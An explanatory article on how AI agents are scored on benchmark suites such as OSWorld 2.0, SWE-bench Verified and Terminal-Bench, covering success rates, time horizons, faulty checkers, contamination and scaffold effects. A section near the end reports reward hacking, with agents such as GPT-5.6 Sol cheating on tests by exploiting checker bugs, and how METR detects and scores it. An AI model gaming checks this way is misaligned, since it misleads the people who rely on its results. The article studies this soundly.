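# Measuring how often AI agents complete benchmark tasks, and how fast that rate is rising

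## What an attempt, a success rate and a doubling are

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal without help. While a chatbot answers a question with one piece of text, an agent built on the same model can open files, run programs and click through websites, then look at the result and act again. Researchers mostly measure agents by giving them a fixed set of tasks and counting how many they complete. Most public claims about how capable agents are, and how fast they improve, are based on that count.

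The *scaffold* (many papers call it a harness) is the software around the model that gives it tools, a memory of earlier steps and the loop it runs in. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. A *task suite* is a fixed collection of tasks on which researchers compare agents. An *attempt* is one independent run of an agent on one task, from a fresh start to a final result, within a stated budget of steps, time or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

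### One attempt, from instruction to score

One task in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a suite of 108 computer tasks by the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, is to submit an expense claim, for example. The agent uses a desktop computer with working imitations of an email account, a bank's website and a company's old reimbursement portal. It is told to submit the claim and has to find most of what it needs itself.

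The agent receives a screenshot and replies with an action, such as a click or some typing. The scaffold carries out the action, waits three seconds and returns a new screenshot. The agent reads the reimbursement guideline for account codes and upload rules, looks for receipts and e-tickets in the mailbox, and matches them to charges in the bank account. The instruction leaves out the employee's details, so the agent has to find them in an earlier expense report. While it works, a new email can arrive that changes what the claim should contain. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user, who is played by a second AI model. Then it checks the form and submits it. Across the suite, the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, and Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task.

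The attempt ends when the agent stops or runs out of steps; the main experiments allowed 500. A scoring program then compares the final state of the computer with a list of checkpoints, on average 27 per task. The agent's own report does not determine the result. In an example from Anthropic, an agent says it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. On the strict measure, an attempt at the expense claim earns a 1 for a full score and a 0 for anything less. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a later test of another scaffold on the same suite, states this rule explicitly.

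Scoring the final state lets an agent choose its own method. *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on command-line tasks. In one task, agents had to extract login details from a recording of network traffic. They used different programs from the ones in the human solution, and the scoring program accepted the result. In another task, which was to build a piece of software, one agent took a version label for the name of an instruction file when it was the name of a build option. The work looked plausible, but the end state was wrong, so the attempt counted as a failure. Attempts that reached the time limit without a correct result also counted as failures.

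An agent that scores 0 on a task may therefore have finished much of it. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model in the *OSWorld 2.0* experiments, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks, but its average partial score was 54.8%. The completion rate is more useful to someone who wants the claim filed, but it doesn't show whether an agent is getting closer to completing the tasks it still fails.

### From attempts to a success rate

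A model's output varies from run to run, so the same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. Researchers therefore repeat the attempt. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, launches six independent runs for each task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The *per-attempt success rate* is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the tasks of a suite. Suppose a suite has four tasks and an agent makes six attempts at each, with 6, 6, 3 and 0 successes. Its estimated success rates are 100%, 100%, 50% and 0%, which average 62.5%, although no single task has that rate. Real results are similarly uneven. METR found that an agent running GPT-5, an OpenAI model, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

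A success rate also depends on the suite as much as on the agent, so a figure such as 80% is meaningful only if the reader knows which tasks it covers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, an earlier version of the suite, and 20.6% on *OSWorld 2.0*. The older tasks take a person a median of about two minutes, and the new ones take about 48 times as long.

### Why question-and-answer scores predict little about long work

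Before AI agents, developers tracked progress mainly with exams in subjects such as mathematics, law or reading, where each question had one answer. According to a New York Times article that The Indian Express reprinted in April 2026, these exam scores were useful but worked poorly for systems meant to act on their own for minutes or hours.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a simplified model in which an agent carries out each step correctly with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and any single error ruins the task. The probability of completing a task of *t* steps is then *p*^*t*. An agent with *p* = 99% would complete a 318-step task about 4% of the time, while one with *p* = 99.9% would complete it about 73% of the time. On a test of single questions, the two agents would differ by less than one percentage point.

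Under the same model, success falls to a chosen level *s* after approximately ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and about 693 at 99.9%. Small gains near the maximum score on a question-answering test can therefore accompany large gains in the length of work an agent can finish, so a flattening exam score is weak evidence that agents have stopped improving.

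Neither assumption holds exactly, because agents can notice and repair mistakes, and their accuracy may not stay constant. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Even the best model's accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns when it had to answer without writing out intermediate reasoning. A constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have left it at 86% after 15 turns. The researchers then planted errors in the record of earlier turns and found that models made more mistakes when their context contained mistakes. "Thinking" models, which reason in text before they answer, did not show this effect, and GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. The formula *p*^*t* is thus a poor forecast for any particular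 agent, but it does explain why researchers have to measure long work directly.

### Why forecasters want a rate of change

A success rate describes agents on the day of the test. A company deciding what to automate, or a government writing rules that will take effect in two years, needs to estimate how agents will perform later, and a single success rate is not enough for that. Investors also look at the trend, and The Indian Express describes them studying METR's chart of progress for signs that the AI boom is slowing or speeding up.

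There is also a statistical reason. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper behind that chart, are more confident in the slope of their trend than in the figure for any one model. If the tasks in their sample happen to be easy for AI, every model's figure will be too high by a similar factor, which raises the whole trend line but barely changes its slope. Even a figure that is ten times too high shifts forecasts by only 3.3 doublings, or slightly under two years at the paper's seven-month doubling time.

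People usually state such a rate as a *doubling time*, the calendar time in which a measured quantity doubles along a fitted trend. Some instead count progress per *model generation*, from one release to the next in a developer's line of models. The interval between releases varies, so converting a claim about generations into one about years requires stating the interval. A new generation also doesn't necessarily double the measured quantity. For example, full completion on *OSWorld 2.0* under the same conditions rose from 18.2% with Claude Opus 4.7 to 20.6% with Opus 4.8, a factor of 1.13.

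### How often a success rate can double

A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so arithmetic limits how many times it can double, regardless of the AI agent being measured. A rate of 2% can double five times, to 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%, but a sixth doubling would take it to 128%. In general, a rate *p* can double at most *n* times, where *n* is the largest whole number for which *p* × 2^*n* is at most 1.

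| Starting success rate | Doublings still possible | Rate after the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 | 64% |
| 5% | 4 | 80% |
| 10% | 3 | 80% |
| 20.6% (Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0) | 2 | 82.4% |
| 40% | 1 | 80% |
| 83.5% (Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified) | 0 | – |

SWE-bench Verified, a suite of software problems from public Python projects, provides a real example of the 40% row. Anthropic reports that models went from 40% to over 80% on it in one year. The success rate on that suite cannot double again, since another year of the same trend would take it to 160%. Agents may still improve, because a move from 90% to 99% removes nine in ten failures even though it raises the success rate by only a tenth. Researchers can also write a harder suite, as XLANG Lab did. Scores then start lower and can double again, but only because the tasks have changed.

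So when someone claims that the capability of agents keeps doubling, either the success rates are still low or the claim is about another quantity, usually the *time horizon*. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that researchers predict an agent will complete with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. The human time is a measure of difficulty. METR warns against reading it as how long an agent can work alone, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

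Unlike a success rate, a time horizon has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues put the 50% time horizon at 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, and at 110 minutes for its o3, released in 2025. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or between eleven and twelve doublings. A success rate could grow by that factor only if it started at about 0.03% or lower.

An agent's time horizon grows much faster than its success rate on a fixed set of tasks. In the same paper, the tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those it completes half the time. Suppose an agent completes one-hour tasks 50% of the time, and the ratio between these two task lengths stays at five. Its 50% time horizon has to grow to five hours before it completes one-hour tasks 80% of the time. The horizon has then doubled more than twice, while the success rate on one-hour tasks has risen by a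 factor of 1.6. At one doubling every seven months, this would take about 16 months.

Popular accounts often miss this distinction. Semafor's *Large language models improving exponentially, report finds* (2025) opens with the news that models' "abilities are doubling every seven months". It mentions that researchers ranked tasks by how long humans take over them, but not that this length is what doubles. A reader who takes "abilities" to mean the share of tasks completed would conclude that an agent that now completes 50% of tasks will complete all of them in seven months. The item drew on an account in IEEE Spectrum of models' growing ability to "reliably complete harder tasks". That account does mention task length, but its example of a level of reliability is 50 percent of the time, which few people would ordinarily call reliable.

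## Building the tasks and deciding when one has been completed

Every success rate and time horizon is calculated from a list of passes and failures. The people who build a task suite choose the tasks and write the programs that grade each attempt. Their choices can change the same agent's score by ten percentage points or more.

### Where the tasks come from

The easiest way to get tasks is to reuse work that somebody has already done. *SWE-bench* (2023) collected 2,294 problems from 12 popular projects written in the programming language Python and hosted on GitHub, a website where programmers develop software together. Each problem pairs an issue (a user's report of a bug or request for a feature) with the pull request (a proposed code change) that resolved it. The project's history contains a description of the problem, the code from before the fix, a human solution and usable tests.

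Other builders write tasks specifically for their benchmarks. HCAST, METR's main suite of software tasks, has 189 tasks in 78 families of similar tasks, according to *Think Fast* (2026). Most are based on real work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. For a cybersecurity task, the builders have to supply a deliberately vulnerable system to attack. Security researchers call a large simulated network of this kind a cyber range. RE-Bench, which Kwa and colleagues describe, is much smaller, with seven open-ended research problems that are each meant to take an expert about eight hours. One is to minimize the running time of a program that trains a language model, without changing what the program does.

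*OSWorld 2.0* needed complete real-world office workflows, which companies rarely publish because they contain confidential data. Interviews with professionals gave good tasks but took too much time, and questionnaires gave few usable ones. A language model generated many ideas quickly, but the files were unrealistic and the steps had little to do with each other. In the end, a small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks, reconstructing workflows from tutorials, Reddit discussions and their own jobs.

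### From an idea to a working task

Terminal-Bench is a suite of command-line tasks. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four parts of each task: a written instruction, a container (a sealed software environment that starts in the same state every time), a set of tests, and a reference solution that demonstrates a valid approach.

The environment has to stay the same from one attempt to the next. Live websites change their layout and block automated visitors, so *OSWorld 2.0* uses self-hosted imitations of 31 web services. Their records agree with one another, including on dates, amounts and earlier messages.

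Then the builders need a program to check the agent's work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each SWE-bench problem has two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The other passes both before and after, which shows that the fix hasn't broken anything else. The agent never sees either set and has to pass both. Snorkel AI, a data company, says on its *Terminal-Bench 2.0* leaderboard page that Terminal-Bench's tests check only the final state of the container, not the commands that produced it.

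Some tasks have no natural pass mark. A program can always run faster, so RE-Bench gives a continuous score. To convert this score into a pass or fail, Kwa and colleagues set the threshold at the average score of people who had worked on the task for seven to nine hours. These people could use AI tools, which may have raised the threshold. A different threshold would give a different success rate from the same attempts.

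Finally, testers look for faults. For *OSWorld 2.0*, a coding agent wrote the first tests of the scoring rules. Two people then independently completed each task, and several strong AI agents attempted it. Reviewers searched the results for credit that an agent hadn't earned and for correct work that scored too low. For example, if the task is to find the shortest walking route and the scoring covers only the waypoints, a driving route could earn credit.

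| Suite | Size | Source of tasks | What decides a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST | 189 tasks | Written for the suite, mostly from real work | A scoring program for each task, with a threshold where the score is continuous |
| RE-Bench | 7 tasks | Research problems written for the suite | A continuous score compared with that of human experts |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 tasks, selected from SWE-bench | Past issues and fixes in 12 public Python projects | Hidden tests, all of which must pass |
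| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 tasks | Written by hand | Tests on the final state of the container |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 tasks | About 90% written by trained annotators | About 27 checkpoints per task on the final state of the computer |

Faults still get through. Terminal-Bench (2025) released a second version partly because its developers weren't satisfied with how they had verified the first. Six months later, Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of that version's 89 tasks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* gives three causes: outside software had changed since the builders wrote the tasks, limits on time or computing power were too tight for valid solutions to finish, and some instructions didn't match the tests.

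### Choosing tasks because agents fail them

A suite that agents already complete is of little use for measuring progress, so builders often choose tasks that current models fail. Kwa and colleagues warn that this biases comparisons between models and people. They cite HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers filtered candidate questions against the best language models of the time.

Keeping only the tasks that an agent failed also biases the later trend. Suppose a builder has 1,000 candidate tasks, and an agent has a 50% chance of completing each one. The builder runs the agent once and keeps the 500 or so tasks that it failed. The agent's score on those tasks is 0%, but it would score about 50% on a second run, because it failed them only by chance. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the increase would be smaller. Scores will still tend to rise after the release even if agents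 haven't improved, and a trend line that starts at the release will be too steep.

Keeping only the tasks that an agent fails also raises the share of faulty tasks. If 50 of the 1,000 candidates have tests that no correct solution can pass, and an agent completes 80% of the other 950, it fails 190 sound tasks and all 50 faulty ones. A suite made from those failures would be 21% faulty, compared with 5% of the candidates, and no agent could score above 79% on it without cheating. When scores level off, a builder might conclude that the technology has reached its limit.

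Removing easy tasks later has a related effect. Terminal-Bench 4.0 dropped saturated tasks, which nearly all of the best agents complete. If an agent completes 70 out of 100 tasks and the builders remove 40 that it always completes, it scores 50% on the remaining 60. The new version is better at separating strong agents, but a line through the scores from both versions would show a decline even though the agent hadn't changed.

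METR has tried not to choose tasks because current models fail them. It aimed for realistic tasks in HCAST, not the hardest possible ones, and it wrote SWAA, a set of 66 very short tasks, before seeing any model's attempts. The choice of tasks still affects METR's trend. When METR enlarged its combined suite from 170 to 228 tasks, it added 73, removed 15 and changed 53. Most of the tasks it changed or removed had confusing descriptions, errors in the scoring program or easy loopholes. The estimated doubling time of the time horizon since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, because the estimated time horizons of older models went down and those of recent models went up. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The two estimates also used slightly different sets of models, but the change suggests that a one-month difference between published doubling times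 means little.

### Full completion or partial credit

*OSWorld 2.0* describes all-or-nothing scoring as too coarse for long tasks, so it reports partial credit alongside full completion. Partial credit uses more of the information in each attempt, which is useful when agents rarely complete a task.

Credit for unfinished work is easy to get. The open-weight model MiniMax M3 completed 4.6% of the tasks but earned 22.3% of the credit. Partial credit and full completion can also rank agents differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%), but Opus 4.7 completed more tasks (18.2% against 13.0%).

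The more serious problem for measuring progress is that one measure can rise while another stays flat. With one action allowed per step, full completion rose from 13.9% with Opus 4.7 to 18.5% with Opus 4.8, an increase of a third, while partial credit stayed at about 49%. When agents could take several actions per step, both measures rose by about an eighth. The increase from 13.9% to 18.5% is only five tasks, so chance may explain some of it.

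Opus 4.8 scores 20.6% when only full completion counts and 54.8% when partial credit is included. A developer who reported partial credit for a new model beside full completion for an old one could therefore show a large improvement even if the new model were no better.

### Programs, model judges and human reviewers

A checking program is cheap and, if the environment is stable, gives the same result every time. But it can only check what its author specified in advance, which restricts the tasks a suite can include. Kwa and colleagues say that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and less dependent on sensible judgement. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, similarly says that SWE-bench Verified is a biased sample of programming work because its builders needed clearly written issues with unambiguous solutions. Experienced engineers could complete around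 90% of its tasks in under an hour.

*OSWorld 2.0* uses an AI model to judge results that need looser judgement, such as whether an email suits the situation or an edited picture looks right. The model answers yes-or-no questions instead of giving a grade. The team first tested each set of instructions for the model on correct results and on wrong results that look similar. The model's judgements account for 11.5% of the total score and never for more than half of a task's score.

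Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, argue that every added judge is another measuring instrument that needs its own validation. In their own study, two AI models from different companies classified 150 failed attempts and disagreed on 74. Some of these disagreements were about which of nine causes explained a failure rather than whether the attempt had passed, but the researchers sent all 74 to human reviewers.

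The judge may also be the same model as the agent, or a related one. In *LongHorizon-Harness*, the same Qwen model operated the computer, judged the results and played the user who answers the agent's questions. In the original *OSWorld 2.0* experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both judge and user, including for agents built on Claude. This overlap doesn't show that either judge was lenient, but the two sets of experiments did use different judges for the same tasks.

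Human reviewers can notice faults that no test covers, but they are slow and expensive, and they don't always agree. METR's experiment with software maintainers, described below, shows how much reviewers can disagree.

### Correct work that the checker rejects

From their 150 failed attempts, taken from five public suites of web and desktop tasks, Dong and colleagues estimated that 15.3% of failure verdicts are wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. In 10.7% of the attempts, the agent had completed the task but the checker rejected the result. In another 4.7%, the task was impossible. One task in the first version of OSWorld, for example, was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The researchers found 5 wrong verdicts among 23 for one set of web tasks and none among 24 for a set of office-software tasks, but these samples are too small to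 establish a rate for either set.

The size of this effect depends on the score. If 10.7% of all attempts marked as failures were actually successes, a measured success rate of 20% should be almost 29%, but one of 80% should be only about 82%. That percentage is unlikely to stay constant, because as agents improve, they complete the sound tasks, and faulty tasks make up more of the remaining failures.

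That happened with SWE-bench, even after OpenAI had tried to clean it up. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), software experts reviewed 1,699 of the original problems, three judging each problem independently, and the company kept 500. In February 2026 OpenAI reported a closer review of 138 of those 500, the ones its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138.

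In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. For example, one problem requires a tool that reads type annotations in Python code, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses a different one fails immediately. In a further 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description didn't mention. One such task came from a code change that fixed three separate issues. Its description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three. Another 5.1% of the problems had other faults.

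The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, though headlines sometimes apply it to the whole suite. A strong model had trouble with these problems, so they were more likely to be faulty. About 82 were, or 16% of the suite's 500, and the true share may be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%. If agents could never pass those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, which would leave almost no room for the suite to show improvement.

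OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder suite that others had built in a similar way, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* used an automatic filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that roughly 30% of the public tasks are broken.

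A LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, gives the example of a software project whose "is not one of" condition behaved exactly like "is one of" because of a programming error. The benchmark's builders copied the project's tests before anyone had noticed the error, so an agent that implements the condition correctly fails. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, found wrong verdicts on about a third of the SWE-bench Pro attempts it reviewed. Datacurve benefits from that finding, but OpenAI's audit makes it easier to believe.

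Models can still pass some broken tasks. According to OpenAI, the best models pass 80.3% of the public tasks, so if about 30% of the tasks are broken, at least a tenth of the suite must be both broken and passed. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that they accept incomplete work, and the engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the suite. A model may pass others by correctly guessing an unstated requirement or by reproducing a memorized answer.

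### Tasks that a model has seen in training

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of public text and code. If that material includes a suite's tasks or solutions, researchers call the suite *contaminated*. A model may then reproduce an answer instead of working it out.

OpenAI became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one problem, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning referred to such a parameter appearing around a later release of the software, so the model could pass an unfair test because it had information from outside the task.

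OpenAI then tested whether three models had memorized the problems: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It gave GPT-5 the problems and their solutions and had it question each model for up to 15 turns. All three models reproduced the original fix or word-for-word details of the description for some problems, and Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identification number. In the strongest cases, another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away.

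This is convincing evidence of exposure, but it doesn't measure the effect on scores. A model that can recite a fix under persistent questioning may not recall it during an ordinary attempt. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, but it doesn't estimate how many percentage points this added to their scores. Newer models have had more opportunity to be trained on the suite's tasks, so greater exposure may explain part of a rise in scores over time.

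The obvious protection is to keep the tasks private. METR withholds most of HCAST, and when it tests an open-source model through an outside provider, it uses only providers that don't retain data. But outsiders can't find faults in private tasks the way they did in SWE-bench. Dong and colleagues also point out that an agent that can search the web may find a task's answer online during the attempt, even if the task was kept out of its training data. They suggest restricting network access unless looking things up is part of the task.

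### Code that passes the tests but that maintainers would reject

Audits that start from failed attempts can't find undeserved passes. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined successes. METR recruited four maintainers (the people who decide which changes go into a project's official code) from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 code changes written by AI agents. The changes covered 95 problems and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each change, although they could sometimes have guessed from the style.

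Maintainers are inconsistent too, so METR also had them review 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. This time the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divides every agent's acceptance rate by 68%, so an agent with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the score from the automated tests (standard error 2.7 points). Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have gone into the official code. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

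The maintainers often objected to the quality of the code, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions. But some changes broke other parts of the software, and some didn't fix the issue at all.

These conditions favored the agents in one respect, because the maintainers disregarded missing tests, which a human contributor would normally have to provide. But the agents had only one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't produce acceptable code, and it thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. Its finding is that a 60% score on SWE-bench Verified doesn't imply that an agent's first attempt would satisfy the maintainers 60% of the time.

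METR also tested whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence either way. The effect on the time horizon's level is much clearer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, and about 8 minutes when it meant acceptance by the maintainers. If that ratio is the same for every model, the doubling time is the same under both measures, but data from five models on mostly short tasks aren't enough to tell whether it is.

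### When an agent games the checker

An agent can also pass by *reward hacking*, which means satisfying the scoring program without doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden method. The program records these attempts as ordinary successes, so evaluators have to look for them separately. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious attempts, and several people then decide whether to change the score.

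This correction has been manageable for most models, but it determined the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR (2026) detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any public model it had tested with the same scaffold, and calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counts a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
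| As a failure (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The agent couldn't have completed the task honestly |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The agent would do about as well there as on other tasks of similar length |
| As a success | over 270 hours | – | Getting around the checker is as good as doing the task |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from a scoring rule. That difference equals four and a half doublings, or more than two and a half years of progress at one doubling every seven months.

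The difference is so large because the suite has few long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so a few decisions about whether an attempt succeeded determine where the curve ends up. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

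METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and from other test scores that OpenAI supplied that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication, although METR says this review didn't change its conclusions. Counting cheating as failure is the most cautious of the three rules and a sensible default for claims about what an agent can do. But it can understate the ability of an agent that took a shortcut on a task it was able to complete, and it misses cheating that reviewers don't notice. METR adds that the wording of the instructions may affect how often an agent cheats, so the detected rate may not be a fixed property of the model.

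### Checking a published score

A benchmark score depends partly on the version of the task suite. The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists a September 2026 score of 87.4%, plus or minus 1.8 points, for GPT-6 Astra. When Terminal-Bench repaired the 28 faulty tasks in version 2.0, the score of Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold improved by 12.1% with no change to the model. Anyone comparing Astra's score on version 2.1 with an older model's score on version 2.0 would therefore count the effect of such repairs as progress.

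Terminal-Bench counts a task as passed only if the final state is correct, so 87.4% is a rate of full completion and isn't comparable to a partial-credit score. Tests determined whether each task passed, and nobody had to judge the work good enough to use. The margin of 1.8 points covers random variation but not errors from a test that is wrong in the same way every time.

The likely errors can raise or lower the score. According to Snorkel AI, each task in version 2.1 has been solved, though possibly by different agents, so Astra's remaining failures are probably not due to impossible tasks. Undeserved passes are harder to rule out. The tasks are public, so Astra may have been exposed to them in training. The score is more credible if there is evidence that someone checked the successful attempts for shortcuts. Nobody outside the company can do that check if the developer publishes only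 the score and not the attempts.

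## Fixing the conditions of an attempt: scaffold, budget and feedback

A model's success rate depends on its scaffold and budget, even when the suite version and checker stay the same. On *OSWorld 2.0*, letting Claude Opus 4.7 take several actions per step instead of one raised its completion rate almost as much as switching to Opus 4.8 while keeping one action per step. Comparing two models is therefore of little use unless the other conditions were the same or someone has measured their effects.

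### What a report should state

Kang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ThunderSync*, a paper about training agents faster, describe their test conditions in unusual detail. They tested agents on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 4.0 under these rules:

| Condition | Rule in Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Tools | One command-line tool, with at most one call per turn |
| Memory | Up to 131,072 tokens of context; long tool outputs lose their middle part |
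| Turns | At most 300 |
| Generated tokens | At most 1,024 per turn and 16,384 per attempt |
| Time | 120 seconds for an ordinary command; eight hours per attempt on Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| Reasoning | Switched on, with reasoning tokens counting toward the limits |
| Feedback | Every attempt starts afresh, with no test results from earlier attempts |

An agent that uses the full 1,024 tokens allowed per turn reaches the token limit for the attempt after 16 turns, well short of the 300-turn limit. The researchers therefore warn that their scores aren't directly interchangeable with leaderboard results obtained with other budgets.

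A report also has to state which tokens it counts. Scaffolds typically resend the history of the attempt to the model at each step, so input tokens far outnumber output tokens. In one scaffold that *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested, an average attempt used 192,000 input tokens and 7,800 output tokens. A limit of 200,000 tokens would just cover that attempt if it applied to all tokens, but would allow about 25 times as much output if it applied only to output tokens.

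### Crashed runs

Some attempts end for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a server that stops responding or a container that fails to start. If 100 attempts produce 60 successes, 30 failures and 10 crashes, the success rate is 60% when crashes count as failures and 66.7% when the evaluator leaves them out. Leaving crashes out can also make the remaining tasks easier on average, because long attempts have more time to crash.

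Kang and colleagues give a usable rule for repeating attempts. They record infrastructure failures separately and repeat an attempt only if such a failure invalidated it. The repeat uses the same task, model version and random seed, and every repeat stays in the record. Mistakes, refusals and exhausted budgets still count as failures. If a task stays unavailable, they treat the evaluation as incomplete rather than raise the score by dropping the task from the denominator.

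Timeouts are harder to classify, since either a slow agent or a stalled service can cause one. SWE-bench Verified counts an agent timeout as a failure. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a 2026 study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues instead re-ran every attempt in which a single call to the model reached a 90-minute limit. That seems reasonable in their case, because a service fault is the likelier cause. Each call allowed 16,000 tokens of reasoning, and a model would have to be as slow as about three tokens a second to spend 90 minutes writing them.

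### How much the scaffold matters

Koc and colleagues wrote 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records, using more than 10 million real requests to AI assistants as a guide. They ran 12 models in five scaffolds at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task in each combination. One model didn't run in one scaffold, which left 59 model-scaffold pairs and 53,100 attempts.

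Eleven models ran in all five scaffolds, giving 55 average scores. Differences between the models accounted for 95.7% of the variation in those scores, and differences between the scaffolds for 0.36%. The remaining 4.0% came from particular pairings of model and scaffold that did better or worse than expected, and from chance.

Those shares depend heavily on which models are compared. The models' average scores ranged from 18.8% for GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, to 62.5% for GPT-6 Astra, and such a wide range makes the shares of other factors look small. Among the five best models, the model's share falls to 65.6% and the scaffold's rises to 16.5%. The same calculation on the published scores of just the three best models gives about 2% for the model and 55% for the scaffold, because those models' averages were nearly equal (62.5%, 61.9% and 61.4%).

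Percentage points are more useful than shares of variation for comparing leading models. Among the five best models, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores across scaffolds was 9.9 points. Changing the scaffold can also change the ranking. GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in a scaffold called Pi but trailed it by 7.6 points in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold.

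In the restaurant task, for example, the agent had to recommend a restaurant and name the files that settled the choice. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, eight of nine attempts in the Codex scaffold failed only because the answer didn't name the required files, compared with one of nine in the OpenClaw scaffold. When the researchers stopped scoring whether answers named sources and rejected outdated information, Codex moved from fourth to first among the five scaffolds. OpenClaw, which several of the researchers maintain, had originally come first by a hundredth of a point, so the ranking was fragile anyway.

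Crashes may account for some of the apparent effect of a scaffold. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 38.1% in Claude Code, 9.2 points below its average across scaffolds. But 18.9% of those attempts failed every criterion, and Koc and colleagues class such attempts as having left no files. Without them, the score would be about 47%, close to the model's average. If a fault in the connection between model and scaffold was the cause, the rule in *ThunderSync* would require the researchers to repeat those attempts. If the agent simply stopped without saving its work, the attempts would count as failures. The experiment can't show which happened. GPT-6.1 Sol also did badly in Claude Code, at 53.2%, but only 1% of its attempts there left no files, so something else must have lowered its score.

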